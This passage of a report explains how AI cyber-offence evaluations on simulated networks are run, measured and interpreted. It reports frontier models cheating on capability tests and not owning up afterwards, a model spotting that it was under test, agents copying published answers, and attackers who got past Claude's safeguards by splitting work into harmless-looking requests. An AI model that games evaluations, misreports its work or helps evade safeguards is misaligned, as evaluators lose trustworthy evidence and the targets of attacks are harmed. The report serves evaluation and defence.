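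ASD's guidance deals with the same conflict. For tests in which agents can run code or use tools, passwords and networks, ASD advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse each of them. It also advises testers to give the agent as few permissions as possible and to use passwords or access keys that expire quickly and can be cancelled at once. This limits the damage if something fails, but a short-lived key can still be misused while it works.

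### Before, during and after a run

Before a run, builders need to check every outbound path, including those that support services use. GQ had no tool for confirming that its rules worked as intended, and Kreibich and colleagues suggested generating test traffic automatically. Builders could have every host run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside machine they own, and watch that machine for connections.

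Operators should repeat the isolation check whenever they change the system. As of 2007, the DETER testbed had lost isolation only when its operators made experimental changes to its control software. Ostrenga and colleagues therefore wanted that software kept stable while malware was running. Their plan also required researchers to test each experiment without malware and turn on its isolation before the system released any. In the worm study, the launch check similarly prevented the worm from starting if a rule was missing.

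Monitoring has to continue throughout the run, because a rule that worked on the first day may fail on the fifth. It should also cover permitted traffic, because an agent can misuse a permitted service, as agents did in AISI's *Incident Report*. DETER logged only the traffic that its rules prohibited, which made sense when researchers had approved each connection in advance, but such a log would miss this kind of misuse. If a range has internet access, outsiders also need to know whom to contact about its traffic. Britain's NCSC advises making an agent's traffic easy to trace to its operator, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

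The operators should decide in advance what will end a run. Under the scheme of Wroclawski and colleagues, a researcher whose experiment broke its limits might receive an email or lose the experiment. If one of the testbed's barriers failed, the whole testbed would stop, because that should never happen. FakeCorp's monitoring program instead repaired a missing rule, and the launch check blocked new copies in the meantime. An automatic repair closes the gap quickly, but copies of the worm already running can carry on, and something may have left before the repair. It would be safer to repair the rule, pause every virtual machine and examine the logs before continuing.

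ASD also recommends testing the emergency shutdown. AISI stopped its July tests within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, but an agent can do a lot in much less time, as one did on Booz Allen's industrial bench. Pausing every host through the hypervisor is faster than finding each copy of a worm.

DETER's plan was to restart the machines after an experiment and overwrite their disks before anyone else used them. Restoring saved disks serves the same purpose for virtual machines, but cameras, controllers and other physical devices need more care because malware may survive in their firmware.

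The results can carry malware out of the range too. Ostrenga and colleagues planned to scan log files with antivirus software before releasing them, which was the main reason they supported only malware that scanners could recognise. Scanning would be unreliable for code an agent has just written. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping any agent-written programs inside the range and exporting only the measurements they need, in plain text.

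## Measuring what an agent did

A run on a cyber range can last for days and use tens of millions of tokens. Testers reduce it to a few numbers, such as the steps the agent completed, the hosts it controlled and the money it spent. Each number omits part of what the agent did, so the same runs can look impressive or poor depending on which number the testers report.

### What each measure leaves out

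On a range with a planted route, the average number of completed steps shows progress even when no run reaches the end, but it can hide large differences between runs. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, the model averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The average also doesn't show why a run stalled. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

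The share of runs solved is simpler, but it treats an agent that stopped one step short like one that achieved nothing. Some testers instead count the tasks that a model solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, while its average success rate on the longer scenarios of CyScenarioBench was 59%. Solving a task once can take very little reliability. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

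1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The higher figure matters if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but much less if the first failure alerts the network's owner.

The obvious measure of a worm is the number of hosts it controls. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the worm gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 of FakeCorp's 33 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70%. The researchers appear to have divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified, instead of 33.

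A count of hosts also doesn't show how many attempts the worm needed. The paper reports a success rate of 44% per attempt, but its counts for individual hosts work out to about 34%. The higher figure may leave out attempts that never found the weakness. The worm reached 70% of the hosts because its copies kept returning to the difficult ones. A printer also counts as much as a server full of customer records.

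How long an attack takes depends on the computers running the model as well as on the model's skill. On Zero Energy, the hardened network without a planted route, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Defenders can use the median to estimate what to expect from a typical attack and the fastest run to estimate how little warning they might get.

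Time and cost become more useful measures once models solve everything. GPT-6 Astra also solved every Zero Energy run it completed, so the share of runs solved did not distinguish the two models. But its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Tokens are a convenient measure of effort for one model but a poor guide to what different models cost to run. A run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, by AISI's estimate. A cheap model that usually fails may therefore still be the better bargain for an attacker. Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, takes this into account:

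cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If ten runs cost $85 each and two succeed, each success costs $425. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that this figure first falls as the token budget grows, because more runs have time to finish, and later rises, because runs that have gone hopelessly wrong keep using tokens. The figure includes only what the testers pay, so it leaves out the risk that a failed attack gets the attacker caught.

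### Agents that take another route

Counting steps works only if the agent follows the planned route. Suppose an agent completes six of 32 steps, then finds a flaw the builders missed and uses it to take over the whole network, which is the last step. A program that credits only the planned steps the agent completed might record seven, a score that doesn't show the attack succeeded. A program that marks every earlier step as complete once the agent reaches the last one would record 32, crediting the agent with 25 steps it never attempted and skills it did not show.

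Testers can reduce this problem by scoring the final objective separately and reading the transcript of any run that skips steps. A fixed order of steps can also hide an agent's ability to complete later ones, as happened on Cooling Tower, where models got stuck before the industrial part.

On Zero Energy, AISI scores only whether the agent recovers a scrambled copy of one administrator's password, so an unexpected attack can earn full credit. Partial progress is not scored, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures all score zero, however far it got. Milestones that do not depend on the route would help distinguish these failures. They could include the first account captured, the first host with administrator access, and the first host reached in the research forest.

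### The Last Ones and the token budget

The longest public series of results comes from The Last Ones, where AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Giving models ten times as many tokens raised their scores by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens.

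Mythos Preview then solved the range in three of ten runs in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of the model had solved it in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results from a test it ran with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release it for anyone to download. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished one run in ten, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four closed models had solved the range, the best in seven of ten attempts.

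Progress on the range is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, a doubling added a little under two steps. At that rate, the model would need several hundred times more tokens to get from step 16 to step 32, and each run would cost more than $30,000. Newer models reached step 32 within the original budget of 100 million tokens, so better models contributed far more than a bigger budget could have.

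A small token budget can still hide what a good model can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, all the models would have failed, including those that can take over the network.

The same effect appears in AISI's shorter tasks, where each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The budget has an even greater effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the leading models' 80% horizon from about two hours to 14.

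The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends beyond the tasks AISI used to make it. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Such estimates can change a lot. For The Last Ones, AISI estimated the human time at 14 hours in its original study and at about 20 hours in later posts.

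AISI now recommends publishing a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score. The number of runs behind each part of the curve also matters. In AISI's April chart, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average of 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. A bend there could come from the change in sample rather than from the model.

### How much ten runs can show

Six solved runs in ten looks twice as good as three in ten, but small samples vary a lot by chance. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a model that solves a share p of n runs, the two ends of the interval are:

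(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval is 57% ± 26 percentage points, or 31% to 83%. The table applies the formula to results on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
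| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

(The range of 7% to 65% given earlier for Cooling Tower also comes from three successes in ten, but uses a more cautious method.)

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview overlap widely. Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is better. Together, the two models succeeded in nine of their 20 runs. If those nine successes had been distributed at random among the runs, the models' totals would have differed by at least three about 37% of the time. Ten runs each are therefore too few to show which model is better.

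By the same calculation, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. AISI presents the newer version as a notable jump in capability, and the stronger evidence for this is that it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $85 a run, that is $3,400 per model, which seems cheap for a result that may influence a decision about whether a model is safe to release. The average number of steps completed can separate models with fewer runs because it includes progress made in failed runs. Kimi K3's one success in ten is hard to distinguish statistically from GPT-5.5's three, but its average of 17 steps is far below the leaders' 28.5.

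Testers can vary the number of runs per model. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. More runs are especially useful on ranges where results vary widely between runs, as they did in Liu and colleagues' eight networks.

A perfect score leaves some uncertainty too. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, which gives an interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11, but Mathur reports that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth run short. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with the model. If an agent's own actions crash the range, leaving out the run would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

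### Checking the hosts from outside

All of these figures depend on knowing what happened on the hosts. The agent's own log is the easiest source, but it can be wrong even without any intent to deceive, because a command may report success when it has failed or the agent may misread the result. The worm study had a further problem because its event logger was part of the worm's own code, which the agent sometimes edited.

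The researchers therefore compared the logs with ground truth, a record of what had happened on the hosts that didn't rely on the worm's account. After each run, a program outside the worm's control logged in to every virtual machine with passwords set up in advance. It looked for running copies of the worm and traces of copies that had stopped. A second program, running on the hypervisor's server, contacted the remote-access software that the worm had installed and checked whether it had administrator rights. The paper reports only successes that appeared in both the logs and the checks.

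This is much better than trusting the logs, but the first program still relied on information from the captured machine, which an intruder with administrator access can falsify. The worm had no instructions to hide, so this probably mattered little here. With a stealthier agent, testers would need to pause the machine and inspect its disk and memory through the hypervisor.

The checks also took place after the run, so they could show that a host had been captured but not always when. The researchers reconstructed the timing from the logs. Their count of captured hosts is therefore more trustworthy than their curve of how quickly the worm spread. Hourly snapshots of every host would have given them an independent record of both.

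### Language models as judges

Software can check whether an agent has administrator access, but it is harder to check whether the agent correctly identified a vulnerability. An agent may write "possible SQL injection in login form" where the builders' notes describe the same vulnerability in other words. The worm's developers used a separate language model to check whether the two descriptions matched. They report that, by this measure, the worm correctly identified the vulnerability in 82% of attempts.

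They also used a language model to label the reasons for failure. Fixed markers in the logs showed whether an attempt had failed at finding the weakness, exploiting it or copying the worm. The language model then read the commands from that stage and picked a reason from a list. It attributed 66% of failed exploitation attempts to faulty code or commands, and another 25% to the worm identifying the right type of weakness but failing to locate the component that contained it.

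A judge of this kind can be wrong in a consistent direction, and more runs do not cancel out that error. It may give a vague guess too much credit because it has already seen the right answer. An agent that lists ten possible weaknesses also has more chances of a match than one that names only one. When the judge has to pick one reason for a failure from a list, its choice can be misleading if the failure had several causes or none that the list includes.

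These errors would not affect the number of captured hosts, which the researchers checked directly, but they could affect the paper's explanation of the results. The researchers conclude that the worm was held back mainly by imprecise coding rather than poor strategy, and they expect better models to fix this. If the judge mistook strategic errors for coding errors, better coding would help less than they expect.

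The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample without seeing the judge's answers, then publish how often they agree with the judge. The paper's description of its data analysis doesn't mention such a comparison. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable these judges are.

### Runs that break the rules

An agent can also reach the objective without showing the ability being tested. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined this in the institute's capture-the-flag tasks. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

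AISI used a language model to search the records of 475 runs for each of five models. All five had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model did so:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
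| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to plausibly be due to chance, if the runs are independent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI thinks training methods have a large influence.

These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not mean that 8% to 14% of the scores were false. AISI's staff also read the transcripts behind its published results, and to their knowledge no successful cheating went unnoticed. But the institute says the rates are lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Cheating did more damage elsewhere, significantly affecting an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

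Testers cannot rely on asking the model afterwards what it did. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help, since Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, according to The Decoder. Testers need a record of the actions themselves, made by software the agent cannot change.

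Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run that contains cheating. Counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have succeeded without cheating. Discarding it may favour a model that cheats mainly on tasks that are difficult for it. It is often fairest to close the loophole, repeat the run and publish the number of cheating attempts separately.

On a range without a planted route, the rules for what counts as a legitimate attack need particular care because testers want the agent to find routes they didn't expect. The rules should allow the agent to exploit an unexpected flaw in a target host, but not to attack the scoring software. Testers should write them down before the first run, because after seeing the results they may be tempted to call an unwelcome success cheating.

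### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

A setup error can make a task impossible, as happened with one host in most of the FakeCorp runs. A model that appears to complete an impossible task has probably found a way around it. AISI discovered that one of its tasks was impossible after a model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert.

Other errors make a task too easy. CAISI found that the answer to one public challenge was in a settings file that agents could read. In another set of tests, agents had to exploit a known flaw and cause a specific effect on a server. Some caused the effect without using the flaw, for example by overwhelming the server with data until it stopped responding. That result might be enough for an attacker, but it does not show that the model could exploit the flaw.

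Agents with internet access may also look up the answer. Cybench contains 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and many of these challenges have published solutions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did the same.

Cutting off internet access prevents this, but a model can still use answers it saw in training. This is harder to detect because the model may produce the right attack without showing where it learned it. Keeping tasks private helps, and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* says the company designs its tasks to avoid overlap with public challenges and does not publish them. However, outside researchers cannot check whether private tasks are fair, as they can with public ones.

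Another remedy is to use flaws newer than the model's training data, as the researchers did on three of FakeCorp's hosts. The worm gained administrator access to those hosts in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It could not have memorised the flaws, but the researchers had given it public information about them, including instructions for exploiting two. The result therefore shows that the worm could use a newly published attack, but doesn't show that it could discover one.

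## What kinds of claim a range result can support

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, its hardened company network with no planted route, in all 12 of its runs. People could use this result to support at least four claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Possibility: an AI agent can take over this network without human help.
- Comparison: GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this kind of attack than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in every attempt.
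- Rate on the range: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds nearly every time it attacks Zero Energy.
- Rate in real companies: GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed nearly every time it attacked a real company with similar defences.

The evidence is good for everything except the rate in real companies, though each claim needs some qualification.

### Construct and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its users think it measures. For example, a test of whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities lacks construct validity if the model can recall the flaw from its training data.

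External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. It can conflict with construct validity. For example, turning off internet access improves construct validity because it stops a model from looking up the flaw. But Gekker and colleagues point out that this also makes the test less like a real attack, since real attackers are online.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models could not look up answers online. The range also tests discovery better than most because nobody planted a route for the models to recognise. What the two Astra models did looked much more like research than remembering a known attack. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

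An agent that recognises it is being tested may act more recklessly or more cautiously than it would on a real network, which is another threat to external validity. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment on its research platform. The agent identified AISI by name despite the institute's countermeasures.

### Showing that an attack is possible

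One success is enough to show that an attack can happen. The testers have to confirm that the agent reached its goal without cheating and that they have described the conditions correctly. They don't need many runs or a realistic network. On Zero Energy, the goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, a string that no agent could plausibly guess, so a false success is unlikely.

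A claim based on a range result has to include the conditions under which it holds. After Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts, CAISI concluded that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access. This conclusion states its conditions, but it still goes slightly further than the evidence because it generalizes from the takeover of one simulated network to a whole class of real ones.

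A model's failure on a range does not show that the attack is impossible. According to Infobae, AISI said that GPT-5.6 Sol might solve Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or a different setup. A developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous therefore has to show that the testers tried hard to get its best performance. Even then, the model may succeed if someone soon builds a better harness.

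### Showing that one model is better

To compare two models fairly, testers have to give them the same network, the same budget and equally good harnesses, and make enough runs to rule out luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, three failures distributed at random among those attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 would all be Sol's only about once in 455 times.

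The two Astra models are harder to rank because both solved every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But time also depends on the computers running the model, and cost also depends on OpenAI's prices, so neither measures only skill.

Construct validity matters here too, because "better at cyberattacks" can mean several things. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and Sol the same sets of short challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Sol averaged 85%. On evasion, they scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had software that could block an attack but no security team to hide from, so it mainly tested abilities on which the models differ. Its results don't show that GPT-6 Astra would be harder to detect than Sol.

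### Showing how often an attack succeeds

To estimate a success rate, testers need runs that do not affect one another, which is one reason to reset the range completely between runs. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs were independent, its true success rate on Zero Energy is probably at least 76%. That figure applies only to the versions of the model and range that were tested, and to the harness used. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

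More runs would make the estimate more precise, but only for this network. For a claim about hardened networks in general, the sample size is the number of networks, and AISI tested one. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 21% to 100% for one success in one attempt. Even this interval assumes that AISI picked the network at random from those that companies use, but its staff and advisers designed it.

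### From the range to real companies

An attacker who wants to take over a real company has to get in, complete the attack, and avoid being stopped:

chance of takeover = chance of getting in × chance of completing the attack if nobody interferes × chance that nobody stops it in time

Zero Energy mainly measured the middle term. Suppose attackers get in 20% of the time and defenders fail to stop half of the attacks that follow. A model that never fails once inside would then take over 10% of the companies it attacked:

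0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

The 20% and the half are only examples, and a range like Zero Energy cannot supply the real values.

Initial access deserves its own tests because attackers gain it in ways that many ranges leave out. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service, according to the annual report of Britain's NCSC, as summarised in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

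### Zero Energy's limits

AISI published a long list of ways in which Zero Energy was easier or less realistic than a live network. These limitations affect the four claims differently.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally stop them from helping with attacks. The claims about the possibility, the comparison and the rate on the range still hold for models without safeguards, but they don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. This limit matters less if attackers can get around the safeguards, or if they can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

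Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, because such models have recently trailed the leaders by four to six months. That forecast is plausible but uncertain. When AISI measured the gap earlier in 2026, it warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps.

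No human or AI team responded to alerts on Zero Energy. The result therefore shows what the models can do on an unattended network. The rate in real companies could be much lower, depending on when defenders are working. An attack of median length that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, when a team that works office hours might only just have started on the night's alerts.

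Some Windows protections were off, including one for stored passwords, and the software lacked recent fixes. The possibility claim still holds if it states these conditions. The comparison probably holds too, since Sol failed even with the protections off. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate might fall if AISI turned the protections on. Finding out would require repeating the runs on hosting that supports the password protection.

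The network was small and had no cloud services. This doesn't affect claims about the range itself, but it makes the result weaker evidence about real companies, most of which use cloud services. Adding them could make a takeover easier, because the agent would have more systems to attack, or harder, because the cloud provider might notice the attack.

The router fault matters most for the possibility claim because it changes what the models achieved. AISI meant the models to take over an outward-facing host before they could reach the protected internal servers. The fault let them reach those servers from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. Mathur reports that AISI said the models had in effect started from a position of assumed compromise. The runs therefore show a takeover from inside the network, but not whether the models could have broken in from outside.

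The fault does less damage to the comparison. If Sol had the same advantage and still failed, its failure is stronger evidence of weakness. The rate of 12 in 12 comes from the faulty network and may not hold for the repaired one. According to Diario TI, AISI's review had missed the fault. Reviewers of real networks miss such mistakes too, so the fault was realistic in that respect.

These limits also affect how to classify the models. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to Infobae, AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in this category. The models received only a goal, and their methods were new to AISI, but it is less clear whether a network with a faulty router and missing protections counts as hardened.

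Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This finding and AISI's result can both be true if the two organisations use "hardened" for different levels of defence. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to define a danger threshold before testing, clearly enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's definition would come closer to this standard if it listed the protections a hardened target must have.

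### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

But Haigh also suggested that the newest models might be able to break into some British companies' networks without human help, which he called "perhaps likely". This claim about real companies is much weaker than a success rate, because it requires only that some real networks are no harder to take over than Zero Energy. The range cannot show that such networks exist. For that, Haigh relied on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. This separate knowledge makes his conclusion more convincing than an argument from the range alone, though outsiders cannot check how common such networks are.

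According to Diario TI, Haigh added that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. His advice to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date is reasonable even without a precise success rate, because a company only has to accept that an attack it thought required skilled people may now be possible and cheap without them.

### Errors in both directions

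AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since better tools or more computing power could only add to what they have already done. But it would be wrong about their success rate in real companies, which defenders could push well below what the models achieved on the range.

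Ranges overstate the danger mainly because they lack defenders. Ranges with planted vulnerabilities also give the agent something to find on nearly every host and guarantee that a route to the target exists.

Several other features of ranges make them understate what an agent can do. A run that reaches its token budget counts as a failure even if the agent was making progress. With the internet off, the agent can't look up documentation or download a tool. It may also have a poor harness. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran GPT-5 in three harnesses on a university's live network. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten human professionals in their own harness, ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in an older harness called CyAgent.

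Human help can also raise the score, but AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could assist a human attacker. A skilled person might notice that the agent is stuck and suggest another approach. An unskilled person may contribute little, as RAND's earlier study of people working with chatbots suggests.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they have different causes and nobody knows their size. Which error is worse depends on the decision. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict can hold back a useful model and reduce trust in evaluators. Someone deciding whether to release a model should therefore worry most about weak harnesses and small budgets. A company estimating its own risk also needs to know how much its defenders would help.

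### ARTEMIS on a university network

Tests on live networks can help check range results because nobody built those networks to be attacked. Lin and colleagues used a university network with about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, mostly Unix machines, with some Windows machines and IoT devices. The ten professionals and the agents each had an account with a student's permissions. The researchers compared ten hours of work by each person with the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. They scored each vulnerability by how difficult it was to find and exploit and how serious it was.

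The better of two ARTEMIS configurations combined models from several companies and came second overall. It submitted 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them valid. It would have come third by number of valid findings and second by their severity, so its high rank does not depend much on the scoring formula.

The ARTEMIS configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the paper's summary gives for professionals. The summary compares that $60 with $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, but the $18 configuration, which used only GPT-5, came seventh.

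The agents and humans missed different things. Eight of the ten people found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it worked through text commands. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the people got into, because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the people did. In one case, it mistook a redirect to the login page for a successful login.

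The researchers then gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising where to look rather than carrying out the attack. In the multi-host ranges of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the best agent still failed more than half the tasks after receiving the most detailed hints. A likely reason is that their tasks required the agent to move between hosts, while each ARTEMIS hint trial concerned a single vulnerability.

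The study also directly compares results from a benchmark and a live network, which is rare. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench challenges with the ARTEMIS harness and 45.9% with the CyAgent harness, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. A tester who had used only Cybench would have concluded that the harness made no difference.

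ARTEMIS confirms that agents can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in a large network that nobody prepared for them, even with models that are now more than a year old. It does not show that an agent could take over such a network, because the task was to find as many vulnerabilities as possible. It also does not provide a success rate, because each ARTEMIS configuration ran only once.

It also doesn't show what would happen if defenders tried to stop the attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. This was reasonable because real people depended on the network, but it means a test on a live network can lack an active defender, just as a test on a range can.

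### Anthropic's espionage report

Real attackers face whatever defences their targets have. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers broke into a small number of them.

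The campaign confirms that agents can carry out much of a successful attack on a real organisation, and shows that safeguards do not always prevent misuse. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), Jason Van der Schyff of the Australian think tank ASPI attributes the incident to the attackers' skill in getting around the safeguards rather than to an unusually powerful model. The attackers appear to have split the work into small requests that looked harmless. Results from models without safeguards are therefore relevant to real attacks, even if most users never see such a model.

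The share of work that the attackers automated doesn't show how well the agent would have done alone. Humans did as little as 10% to 20% of the work, but a person who chooses the target and corrects one bad decision may determine whether the attack succeeds. Zero Energy tested a fully autonomous agent, so the two results measure different things.

Anthropic's report gives only "a small number" of successes out of about 30, which is too vague to calculate a reliable success rate. It covers one campaign that Anthropic caught, and campaigns that escape detection may succeed more often. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Anthropic did not disclose how it detected the campaign or attributed it to China, which makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

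### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had used agent software designed for penetration testing against organisations in several sectors, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They combined this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Some attacks broke into systems or made services unavailable.

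This confirms that AI-assisted attacks on real organisations have spread beyond a single espionage group. But these attacks were much simpler than the one on Zero Energy. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the tools often look for systems exposed to the internet and try weak passwords on them. The NCSC found no new vulnerabilities among those the attackers exploited. The change was in speed, as a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes.

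The attacks are therefore more like those on the easier ranges, which had default passwords and missing checks, than those on Zero Energy. They also mostly involve breaking in, a stage the models could partly skip in Zero Energy because of a router fault. They neither confirm nor refute the finding that a leading model can work out a new route through a hardened network.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses at scale, not because AI has created new kinds of attack, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. If he is right, a company's risk may depend more on how many attackers try than on how the best model performs in a test. An attack that works on only one company in 500 would still break into 200 if someone tried it on 100,000.

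The NCSC's figures do not show how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks of all kinds, 337 of which required its support. Organisations report attacks that they notice and consider serious, so the figures leave out most failed attempts, as well as undiscovered intrusions. To estimate the success rate of AI-assisted attacks, researchers would need records of failed attempts and evidence of whether an agent or a person carried them out.

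## Predicting how far and how fast an attack would spread

A success rate describes one attacker and one target, but each host that a worm compromises becomes another attacker. A modest change in the rate can therefore determine whether the worm takes over a network or dies out after a few hosts. The experiments on FakeCorp, the simulated company network, measured how a worm directed by a language model spreads, but they could not provide several of the numbers needed to forecast its spread on real networks.

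### What the worm study measured

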